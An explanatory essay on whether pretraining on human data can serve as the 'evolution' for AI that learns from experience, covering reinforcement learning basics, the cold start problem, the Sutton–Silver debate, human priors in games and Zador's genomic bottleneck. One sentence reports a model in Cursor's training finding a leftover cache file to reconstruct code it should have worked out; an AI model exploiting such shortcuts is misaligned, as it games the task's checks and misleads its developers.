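# Pretraining on human data as a substitute for evolution in AI that learns from experience

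## Learning from human data and learning from experience

AI systems can learn from records of what people wrote or did, or they can act, observe what follows and adjust. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict an enormous amount of human-written text, which researchers call pretraining, and then improves by trial and error on tasks. Some prominent researchers think pretraining is the wrong way to begin. They argue that animals learn about the world by living in it, and that a machine with general intelligence will have to do the same. A common reply is that evolution equips animals before birth, and pretraining on human data might equip a machine in a comparable way. The dispute is over whether pretraining can substitute for evolution, and whether what a machine learns from human data limits what it can later discover.

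### The basic ideas

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A toy network might estimate the monthly rent of a flat as 20 times its floor area in square metres, minus 50 times its distance in kilometres from the nearest station. For a flat of 40 square metres, two kilometres from the station, the estimate is 700. If the true rent is 760, the training program works out whether to raise or lower each weight, changes both slightly to bring the estimate closer, and moves on to the next flat. Everything this network has learned is stored in those two weights. A real network stacks many such sums in layers, with a simple non-linear operation between them, and a language model has billions of weights, but training adjusts them in the same way.

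A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "The capital of France is", a model might assign "Paris" a probability of 0.6. If the training text does continue with "Paris", the penalty for that prediction, called the loss, is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. Training adjusts the weights slightly to make "Paris" more likely, and at a probability of 0.7 the loss would be 0.36. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is usually measured by the average loss on text the model has not seen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes this average as a measure of how well the raw pretrained model can compress the information in text.

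Next-token prediction is a form of imitation learning, which means learning to do what a demonstrator did in each situation. For an example without language, suppose an engineer spends a week driving a delivery robot across a university campus by remote control, and a log pairs each camera image with the turn the engineer took. A network that learns to predict the turn from the image can then drive the robot much as the engineer did. The log contains no information about whether another turn would have been quicker.

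In reinforcement learning, the robot learns without a demonstrator. It receives an observation (the camera image), takes an action (a turn) and gets a reward. The reward is a number that the designer has tied to the goal, such as −1 for every minute until the parcel arrives. The robot's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, usually by giving each action a probability, such as 0.7 for left and 0.3 for right. Its value function estimates the total reward still to come from a given situation.

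The value function lets the robot learn before the trip ends. Suppose it values the library junction at −8, meaning it expects the trip to take eight more minutes. It tries an unfamiliar lane and after one minute reaches a gate that it values at −3. That minute plus the three still expected gives a new estimate of −4 for the junction, which is better than the old one. The robot moves its estimate part of the way from −8 towards −4 and takes the lane more often. This method is called temporal-difference learning. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field and a leading critic of language models, published it in 1988.

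### How developers build a frontier model

Frontier models, the most capable models of the day, go through both kinds of learning. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) gives the standard order as pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though real pipelines add steps between these. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text competently but is an unreliable assistant. For example, it may well follow a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues next-token prediction on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as a request followed by a good reply. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* describes both of these stages as fitting the model to a fixed external dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text that it generates itself.

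Suppose a model is given a mathematics problem whose answer is 42, and nobody has shown it how to solve this particular problem. The model writes eight solutions, and a program compares each final answer with 42. Two match and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average score is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. In a common scheme, the training program changes the weights in proportion to these differences, making the tokens of the correct solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. The model is the policy here, each token is an action, and the text so far is the observation. The group average takes the place of a value function.

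The program that compares the answers is a verifier, which checks whether an answer is right without relying on human opinion. Verifiers for software can be more elaborate. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026 by Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, describes tasks that begin with working code and a large set of tests. An AI agent deletes one feature and leaves the rest running. The model in training has to rebuild the feature, and its reward depends on the test results, regardless of its method. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to reconstruct part of the code it was supposed to work out itself.

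Checkable tasks became central only recently. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces how the work developers do after pretraining has changed. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned a model on human demonstrations, trained a second network on people's comparisons between answers, and used that network's scores as the reward. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems central to its R1 model. One variant, R1-Zero, applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning it first. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and then merging their skills into one model.

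Even R1-Zero began from a base model, however. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) says that, in general, the base model "initializes the policy". At the first step of reinforcement learning, the policy is the pretrained network, with or without some fine-tuning, and it learns only from attempts it could already produce.

The largest companies have meanwhile shifted a large share of their computing power from pretraining to later stages of training. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, in which pretraining's share falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the fourth quarter of 2026. The share for reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining rises from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates, and all of these are shares of a growing total. If the total grew about tenfold over the period,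 pretraining would use about as much computing power at the end as at the start.

Open models can look quite different. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the compute used in the stages of building Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final pretraining run of the 32-billion-weight version took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one processor working for one hour). The preference tuning and reinforcement learning specific to its reasoning variant took under 100,000. When experiments and failed runs are included, reinforcement learning accounts for 17% of the project's compute.

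Compute is a poor measure of how much a model learns from each stage. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while in reinforcement learning a single reward may cover a whole attempt, which in Cursor's experience can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. Most of the compute goes into generating these attempts, which took 87% of the energy used in the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model's own post-training.

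Comparing models with similar pretraining gives better evidence of what reinforcement learning adds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly equal. They scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining still matters, though. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses experiments with small models to compare ways of splitting a fixed compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the budget was small, putting most of it into pretraining gave the best results, since extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weaker base model. As the budget grew, the best split moved towards reinforcement learning.

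### The era of experience

Sutton and David Silver want this shift to go much further. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, including work on the game-playing system AlphaZero. In April 2025, he and Sutton predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a new generation of agents would reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Their main reasons are that the human data that can still improve a strong model is running out, and that human data cannot contain theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs that people have yet to discover. They conclude that agents need a source of data that improves as they do.

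They fit this into a short history of the field. In an "era of simulation", reinforcement learning mastered games and other closed problems with a precisely defined reward, but did not make the jump to open-ended ones. The "era of human data" brought language models and great breadth, at the price of the older systems' ability to discover knowledge for themselves. The era of experience is supposed to combine the two. Four features would mark its agents:

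- An agent would live in a continuous stream of actions and observations and adapt over months or years, whereas a chatbot usually carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next.
- Its actions and observations would be grounded in the world, so that it might run code, read sensors or operate a telescope as well as exchange text with a person.
- Its rewards would be grounded too, coming from consequences such as exam results or the measured strength of a material, and not from an expert's advance opinion of its answer.
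- It would plan and reason in ways that it had found through experience, which need not resemble human thought or use human language.

People can still provide grounded rewards, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it tasted. An expert who grades the recipe without baking it is not giving a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton add that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and that experience includes interacting with humans. Their broad definition of reinforcement learning covers any adaptation by trial and error, including in-context learning, in which a language model adjusts to information in its current input while its weights stay fixed.

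*Welcome to the Era of Experience* also does not reject pretrained models. Its conclusion refers to "building on today's strong foundations", and an earlier passage says that present technology, with suitable algorithms, is a powerful enough foundation for the agents it describes. Its leading example, the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, was initially trained on human proofs. Read on its own, the paper is a forecast about where most future improvement will come from, and someone who expects that improvement to start from a language model could agree with most of it.

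### The dispute in three steps

Both authors have gone further elsewhere, and that is where the disagreement becomes sharp. It involves three claims:

1. General AI must learn from its own experience of acting in the world.
2. Pretraining on human data can supply the starting point for that learning, as evolution does for an animal.
3. What a machine inherits from people sets a ceiling on what it can learn or discover.

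Someone can accept that experience is indispensable and still hold any view about where a learner should begin. The conflict is between the claim that pretraining on human data is a good starting point and the claim that human data puts a ceiling on a model's abilities, and it depends on how long the ceiling lasts. If the ceiling limits only a model that imitates and never practises, reinforcement learning after pretraining is the way past it, and all three claims can be true. If pretraining keeps limiting the model through everything it learns later, it is a bad starting point, however convenient.

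Silver holds that AI must learn from experience and that human data limits it. In a talk reported by Harris (2025) in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, he played a video of a baby handling toys and said that supplying existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Huang and Lin sum up part of its plan as "No pre-training" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

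Sutton rejects pretraining on human data as a starting point. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and that without a goal it has no standard of right and wrong for testing what it knows.

In the same conversation, Patel made the opposing case that imitation gives a model reasonable ways to approach problems, so it gets some answers right, and experience can build on those answers.

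Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes the comparison with evolution explicitly and regards pretraining as a crude but workable version of it.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, does not fit neatly into either camp. In November 2025 he told Patel that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", which suggests that what pretraining supplies does not yet match what a human learner has.

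## Why learning from reward needs a starting point

The case for pretraining assumes that learning by trial and error from scratch is too slow to be practical. Its speed depends mainly on how often a beginner succeeds by luck, which for many useful tasks is almost never.

### What a prior is

A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before it has any data from that task. Researchers use the word for at least three things: beliefs, inductive bias and initial behaviour.

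In statistics, a prior is a belief held before seeing new evidence, expressed as a probability. Suppose a player in an unfamiliar video game sees something that looks like a ladder and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the character can climb it. The player presses the up key and nothing happens. If the ladder is real, the first press still fails one time in five, because the character may be standing slightly to one side. If the ladder is only scenery, the press always fails. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the observed result under that possibility, and divides by the total. The new belief is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.64. A player who started at 0.5 would drop to about 0.17, and one who started at zero would stay at zero whatever the evidence.

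Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. The two-weight rent network, for instance, can only represent straight-line relationships. Some bias is unavoidable. Suppose a lamp has lit up on each of five presses of a switch. The lamp stays dark on the sixth press under half of the logically possible rules that fit the first five. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, generalises this. If every possible rule is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they have not seen. Learning works because some rules are more likely than others in the real world, and a good learner's bias favours the likelier ones.

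Initial behaviour is what a learner does before its first reward. In a neural network, the starting weights determine this behaviour. A policy with random weights acts more or less at random, whereas pretraining makes some actions more likely than others from the start.

Pretraining supplies a prior in this last sense, as a set of initial weights. It also supplies the other two, though more loosely. The model's probabilities work somewhat like beliefs, and later training can more easily reach solutions close to the starting weights, which is an inductive bias. The network's designers add further bias through its architecture, so even a system that starts from random weights has some prior, as an animal does from evolution.

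### The cold start problem

Suppose an AI agent has to renew a library card on a website. The job takes ten clicks, each page offers 20 things to click on, and only one sequence works. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the renewal goes through and 0 otherwise. If it clicks at random, it succeeds on average once in 20^10 attempts, or about 10^13. At a thousand attempts per second, its first success would take more than 300 years on average. A learner that never succeeds by chance gets no reward to learn from, which is called the cold start problem.

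Now suppose a pretrained agent has never used this website but has a fair idea of what a button marked "Renew" is for, and it picks the right click half the time at each step. It succeeds once in 2^10, or 1,024, attempts, which takes about a second at the same speed.

Training scores each attempt against its group's average, so the weights don't change when every attempt in a group fails. More attempts help only if some succeed. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million attempts, according to John Schulman's count in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). In that many attempts at the library task, the pretrained agent would succeed about 5,200 times even if it never improved, while the random agent would have roughly a one in two million chance of succeeding even once.

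Information theory gives another way to measure the gap. An outcome with probability p carries −log2 p bits of information, so a rare outcome tells the learner more than a common one. The average information in a pass-or-fail result is

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

For the pretrained agent, H(p) is about 0.011 bits per attempt. For the random agent it is about 4 × 10^-12 bits, because success, the informative outcome, almost never occurs. The maximum is 1 bit, when the agent succeeds half the time. Improvement also speeds up further learning. An agent that is right 60% of the time at each step succeeds once in about 165 attempts and learns up to 0.053 bits from each attempt, nearly five times the pretrained agent's 0.011 bits.

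A demonstration, by contrast, gives the most information to the learner that knows least. Showing the random agent the correct ten clicks would give it 43 bits, about as much as it could expect from ten trillion pass-or-fail results. This is the basic argument for learning from people first and from reward afterwards.

The argument depends on reward arriving only at the end. If the website confirmed each correct click, a random agent would need about 20 tries per page, or 200 in all. Self-play also avoids much of the problem, because two copies of the same player each win about half their decisive games from the start. Some learners can therefore start from scratch, but this is difficult on long tasks with no partial credit and no equally weak opponent.

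### How much information reinforcement learning provides

Even with a good starting point, reinforcement learning on language models gains few bits of information for the computation it uses. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that each token of pretraining provides up to 16 bits early on and about 3 bits once training is well under way. In reinforcement learning, a long attempt at a reasoning problem may take more than 10,000 tokens and provide at most 1 bit. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt may take a million tokens and still provide at most 1 bit.

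Schulman's estimate is milder, at roughly 1,000 times less information per token than supervised learning, because it assumes attempts of only thousands of tokens. The two estimates otherwise nearly agree, since both start from about one bit per attempt. Schulman's article also describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-weight model on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. The company used LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small add-on instead. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits. The smallest add-on, with about 3 million adjustable numbers, did as well as retraining the entire model. In supervised training on larger datasets, small add-ons fell behind. This is the pattern one would expect if reinforcement learning provides very little information, though the experiment does not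 measure bits directly.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A graded score could carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly ever is.

That difference in value may explain why reinforcement learning works as well as it does. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which pretraining never does. The essay speculates that this is because the few bits from reward all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern something else. Some support comes from the observation that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its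 own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it gives a signal at every token.

The same explanation implies that reinforcement learning needs a strong base model. A few well-aimed bits can make a small, precise change to a network that is already close to a solution, but they cannot teach a network English. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* endorses Patel's argument that pretraining must first raise the success rate to a useful level. For harder tasks, developers now often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model does more next-token prediction on examples that resemble the target task. In *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues give a theoretical argument that good mid-training helps by narrowing the model's choices to a compact set of useful actions.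 In the library task, an agent that could narrow each page's 20 options to two, including the right one, and then guess between them would be back at one success in 1,024 attempts.

### OpenAI's Universe project

OpenAI ran into the cold start problem in 2016, when it released Universe, a collection of environments for training agents. According to MIT Technology Review, Universe was to include more than a thousand games, plus browser tasks such as filling in forms and changing a web calendar. The browser tasks were called World of Bits. In a statement quoted in bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform*, OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that its agents "don't carry their experience along with them" to new tasks.

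Karpathy worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In *Andrej Karpathy*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he called the project "way too early". An agent that presses keys and clicks at random finds too little reward to learn from, however much computing power it uses. Karpathy thought the agent lacked the internal representations that a network gets from pretraining on language.

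OpenAI later returned to the problem with a pretrained model, which it used in its ChatGPT agent, released in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* reports that the computer-using part of the agent had the internal codename "World of Bits 2". Issa Fulford, who worked on the agent, said the model had to be able to complete tasks at a basic level before reinforcement learning could begin. The team then let it experiment with its tools and rewarded it for results. The reinforcement learning data was tiny compared with the pretraining data.

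This is not a clean before-and-after comparison, because the computing power for training also grew. Another team member, Casey Chu, guessed that it had grown about 100,000-fold since 2017. In the library task, that growth alone would cut the random agent's wait from over 300 years to a little more than a day. But each extra click multiplies that wait by 20, so a task four clicks longer would cancel the gain. For the pretrained agent, each extra click only doubles the wait.

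In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, divides reinforcement learning into three ingredients: an algorithm, an environment and priors. For decades, Yao writes, researchers concentrated on algorithms. OpenAI then focused on environments, and succeeded at the video game Dota and at controlling robotic hands, but never came close to solving web navigation. The missing ingredient turned out to be priors, which came from language pretraining, not from reinforcement learning. Yao suggests that the algorithm may be the most trivial of the three.

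In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2, an early language model, to play text-based games. It needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned did not carry over to others. Yao concluded that the agent also needed to reason in words before acting, for example to work out that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest might hold a weapon. Without that step, much of what the model had learned from text did not affect which action it chose.

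### Human players without their priors

Starting from scratch failed in Universe, one ambitious project, but that failure does not isolate the effect of priors. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, isolated it by keeping people from using their priors. They built a simple game in which a character must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They then changed the game's appearance or controls without changing its underlying structure. Each version had 120 players, who were not told the goal.

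| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
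| Plain blocks for objects, hidden among decoys | 7.7 |
| No visual clues about objects at all | 20 |

Knowing what a key is for helped, but more general assumptions mattered more. Players slowed down most when they could no longer assume that distinct objects are worth investigating, or that similar-looking things behave alike. With all these clues gone, they wandered almost at random and died about 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original game. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep people playing.

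To check whether the changes had simply made the game harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish that game and 6,500 when its objects were disguised. The agent needed about 4 million for either version. In further versions, it slowed down only when similar things no longer looked similar, and then it took nearly twice as long. The researchers attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image. This builds in visual similarity, so the agent had an inductive bias even though it was trained from scratch.

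Priors account for much of people's speed here, though perhaps not all of it. At the rate of the smaller game, 20 minutes of play is around 60,000 key presses. That is still far fewer than the agent needed, even though the players' game was harder. The players still had their knowledge of gravity, arrow keys and games in general, and they may also learn more from each attempt. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, or show which priors came from evolution and which from childhood.

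It does show that a prior can reduce the reward a learner collects. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much. *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about language models as game-playing agents. It argues that a fixed policy taken from a language model doesn't account for how a particular environment works and limits the variety of actions the agent tries.

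### Sutton's objection that there is nothing to be a prior about

Sutton rejects the idea that a language model supplies a prior at all. When Patel suggested it, Sutton replied, "You can't have prior knowledge if you don't have ground truth". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true or about what it is right to do.
2. Such a belief needs a ground truth to test it against. For an action this is reward, and for a prediction it is what happens next.
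3. A language model has no goal, so nothing makes one reply right and another wrong. It also does not predict how the world will respond to what it says.
4. So what a language model has learned is not prior knowledge.

The third premise is partly right. Next-token prediction has a correct answer, the token in the text, but matching a text is different from getting a result in the world. Sutton's point about predicting responses is weaker. Transcripts contain both sides of a conversation, so pretraining also trains the model to predict how people reply. Sutton answers that the model would not be surprised by an unexpected reply and would not change because of it. That objection is about how the model learns in use, and a learner can have a prior even if it is bad at revising it.

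The larger problem is that the conclusion does not follow, because a learner can acquire a belief before there is a ground truth to test it against. Nobody rewarded the pretrained agent for renewing library cards while it was learning to predict text. Once there is a reward, the agent's preferences among buttons become guesses about which click will earn that reward, and these guesses are about ten billion times better than chance. Patel (2025) makes a similar reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, noting that developers have trained pretrained models against objective tests in competition mathematics and programming.

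Sutton had already conceded part of this in the interview. He told Patel that a model can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but that mathematics is a matter of computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. The ChatGPT agent is a useful intermediate case. Nobody can deduce from axioms what an unfamiliar website will do after a click, yet the agent learned from reward on top of a pretrained model. This is much weaker evidence about how a robot could learn to act in a kitchen.

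Sutton's more recent statements are easier to reconcile with the other side. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton said, "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and explained that whatever a mind learns becomes its prior for what comes next. Sutton's complaint there is that people who value existing knowledge tend to neglect learning, and that a deployed language model's weights never change. The Tech (2026) reported from a lecture at MIT that Sutton still wants to design an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world". But Sutton also expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones, since retraining each from scratch would be wasteful. Every robot except the first would then have a strong prior, and the first would still have to get past the cold start.

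### Learning from more than reward

Patel asked Sutton whether reward carries enough information to learn everything a person picks up in a new job. Sutton replied that an agent learns from all its sensations, and that reward is only a small, though crucial, part of them. Besides a policy and a value function, Sutton's agent has a perception component, which works out what situation it is in, and a transition model, which predicts what will follow from each action. The agent can improve the transition model after every action, whether or not it gets a reward.

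Learning from sensations overcomes the cold start when the environment has a structure that the agent can discover piece by piece. In the library task, suppose the right click always opens the next page of the form and a wrong one leads back to the start. An agent that remembers where each click leads and seeks out pages it has not seen can find the whole route in at most 200 attempts, with no reward until the last. If every wrong click instead opened a new page with 20 more options, the agent's map of the pages would have about 10^13 end points and would help little.

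Consistent with this, Thinking Machines says its estimate of one bit per attempt may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes the group-average scheme. An algorithm that also learns to predict its observations could extract much more from each attempt.

Dubey and colleagues trained an agent with an early version of this idea, a curiosity method that adds an internal reward for reaching situations the agent predicts badly. The agent solved the small game, while a standard reinforcement learning method and an exhaustive search were not close to solving it after 10 million steps. Curiosity got it past the cold start, but the agent still needed more than a thousand times as many actions as a person.

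## What evolution gives an animal before it learns

The people who played Dubey and colleagues' games had priors from both evolution and childhood. Evolution's contribution can take four forms. An animal may be born with behaviours, such as walking. It may have biases in what it notices and how it interprets what it senses. It inherits a brain layout and learning algorithms, which affect what it can learn from experience and how quickly. It also inherits drives, such as hunger, which determine what counts as reward. An animal can have some of these without the others. For example, a newborn with strong drives and an excellent learning algorithm might still be unable to do anything useful on its first day.

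### Behaviour and biases at birth

In conversation with Patel, Karpathy illustrates inborn behaviour with a zebra that runs after its mother within minutes of being born. That leaves almost no time for trial and error. Karpathy thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is the brain maturing.

A behaviour that appears early in life isn't necessarily innate, since the animal may have learned it very fast or started learning before birth. Controlled-rearing experiments test this by changing what a young animal experiences. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the example of closely related species of deer mice, which dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. A pup raised by a foster mother of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig.

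Newly hatched chicks are good subjects because they can walk within hours, and experimenters can keep them in the dark until the test. In 2005, Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato showed patterns of moving dots to chicks that had never seen anything before. Some patterns followed the joints of a walking hen, while others moved rigidly or at random. The chicks tended to approach the walking hen pattern, and they were just as willing to approach the pattern of a walking cat. They seem to have inherited a bias towards things that move like animals, but no knowledge of hens in particular. Outside the laboratory, the nearest thing that moves this way is usually the mother, and the chick soon learns what she looks like.

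Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist at Harvard, argues that humans inherit more abstract biases. Under her theory of core knowledge, humans have separate early systems for objects, agents, number and geometry. Infants look longer when an object seems to pass through a solid barrier, which suggests that they expect objects to be solid. This is weaker evidence than the chick experiment, because infants in such studies are often several months old and have spent hundreds of hours looking at objects. Some human biases may appear before birth. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists fetuses' recognition of face-like shapes among the abilities that seem to be built into the nervous system.

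### Zador's case for innate structure

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Children learn from far fewer labelled examples than some AI systems do. One system for answering questions about images trained on more than 10 million, and a child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for about four months to get as many. Many AI researchers concluded that children must have a much better way of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador says this can't be the whole explanation, because other animals have even less time to learn. A colt can walk within hours, and a spider is ready to hunt at birth.

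Natural selection often favours such a head start. Zador imagines two species with the same adult ability. One has 98% of that ability at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first species will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and they can breed sooner. Learning becomes worthwhile when the environment varies. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to learn where the local groves are.

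Most animals combine innate mechanisms with learning. When young rats first explore outside the nest, they form place cells, neurons that fire at particular locations. The tendency to form a map of their surroundings is innate, but rats have to learn each map. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that slowly shapes the learner, and learning as an inner loop within each lifetime. He adds that training an artificial network has to do the work of both loops.

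### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in a finished brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters and so takes 2 bits, which gives 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections. Identifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or around 460 terabytes. That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if all of it described the brain.

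Patel made the same point to Karpathy but gave the genome's size as "three gigabytes of DNA". That would be its size with a full byte for each letter, but two bits are enough to distinguish four letters, so it fits in about 750 megabytes. The smaller size strengthens Patel's conclusion that the genome cannot specify every connection.

This limit doesn't apply to very small animals. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Using 9 bits to identify the target of each connection would take 63,000 bits in total, and the worm's genome can hold about 200 million. The wiring is largely the same across individuals.

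A genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, so it has to encode rules for growing the brain. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", for example, produces a grid of any size. A rule can also leave the details to learning, as in Zador's example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. This bottleneck does not settle how much behaviour is innate, because the rules might build a circuit for spinning webs or little more than a good learner.

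Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. Short rules cannot record every detail of past environments, so the ones that survive selection should generalize to new situations. Zador also notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so it is physically possible for a genome to be larger than the human one. The comparison is only suggestive, because much of the lungfish's extra DNA is repetitive.

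### Passing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether short rules can produce a network that works before it learns anything. They used one artificial network, the p-network, to perform a task such as recognising handwritten digits, and a smaller one, the g-network, to serve as its genome. Each neuron in the p-network has a short binary label. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Running the g-network on every pair of connected neurons generates the whole p-network.

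The two networks develop together. The researchers train the p-network briefly on its task, then train the g-network to reproduce the resulting weights. They then build a new p-network from the g-network's output and repeat the process. The g-network is too small to memorise every weight, so it has to capture regularities in them. In the digit task, 500 rounds compressed a network of 636,010 adjustable numbers into one of 1,973.

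| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network with random weights would score about 10% on these tasks. The method also worked on policies learned through reinforcement learning. In the video game BeamRider, the p-network still played well from the start after about 3,500-fold compression.

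On the photographs, the compressed networks began further along the same learning curve but did not learn faster. The results on new tasks were mixed. Networks built by a g-network trained on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly. When the task changed from photographs to house numbers, a first layer built by the g-network helped more than a direct copy of the trained layer. The network reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. Transferring the last two layers, which were more specific to the photographs, slowed learning.

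The best support for Zador's idea that a bottleneck encourages general solutions came from a simulated running animal. Without compression, the animal often learned odd tricks such as gliding on its back. With 4.9-fold compression, it ran normally and adapted sooner when the researchers increased gravity by half.

These compression ratios are far smaller than the brain's 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks could be compressed much further, because the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. They have not shown this at anywhere near the scale of a brain. Their method also copies learned weights back into the genome, which animals cannot do.

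### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can still influence evolution without changing an animal's genes. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it became known as the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) demonstrated it with a simple simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*.

Their organisms have 20 possible brain connections, and only one of the 2^20 (about a million) ways to set them is useful. Getting 19 right is no better than getting none right, so evolution without learning can't favor organisms that are close to the useful setting.

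Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms. One sets the connection correctly, one sets it wrongly, and the third, written "?", leaves the connection as a switch for the organism to set. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) summarises the set-up as a population of 1,000 organisms in which each gene starts as "?" with probability 0.5, right with probability 0.25 and wrong with probability 0.25. Each organism gets 1,000 learning trials and sets its switches at random on each one. If it finds the useful setting, it keeps it.

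An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. In the first generation, about three of the 1,000 organisms have no wrong genes. If one of these has k switches, each trial succeeds with probability 1/2^k, and its chance of succeeding within 1,000 trials is 1 − (1 − 1/2^k)^1000. Any organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1 + 19n/1000, where n is the number of trials left when it succeeds. This value ranges from 1 for an organism that never succeeds to 20 for one that succeeds immediately.

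| Switches left to learning, with all other genes right | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 12 | 22% | 3.1 |
| 9 | 86% | 11.6 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 |

Without learning, every organism would score 1 except one with all 20 genes right. With learning, replacing each "?" with a right gene shortens the search and raises the score, so natural selection can approach the full set of right genes gradually.

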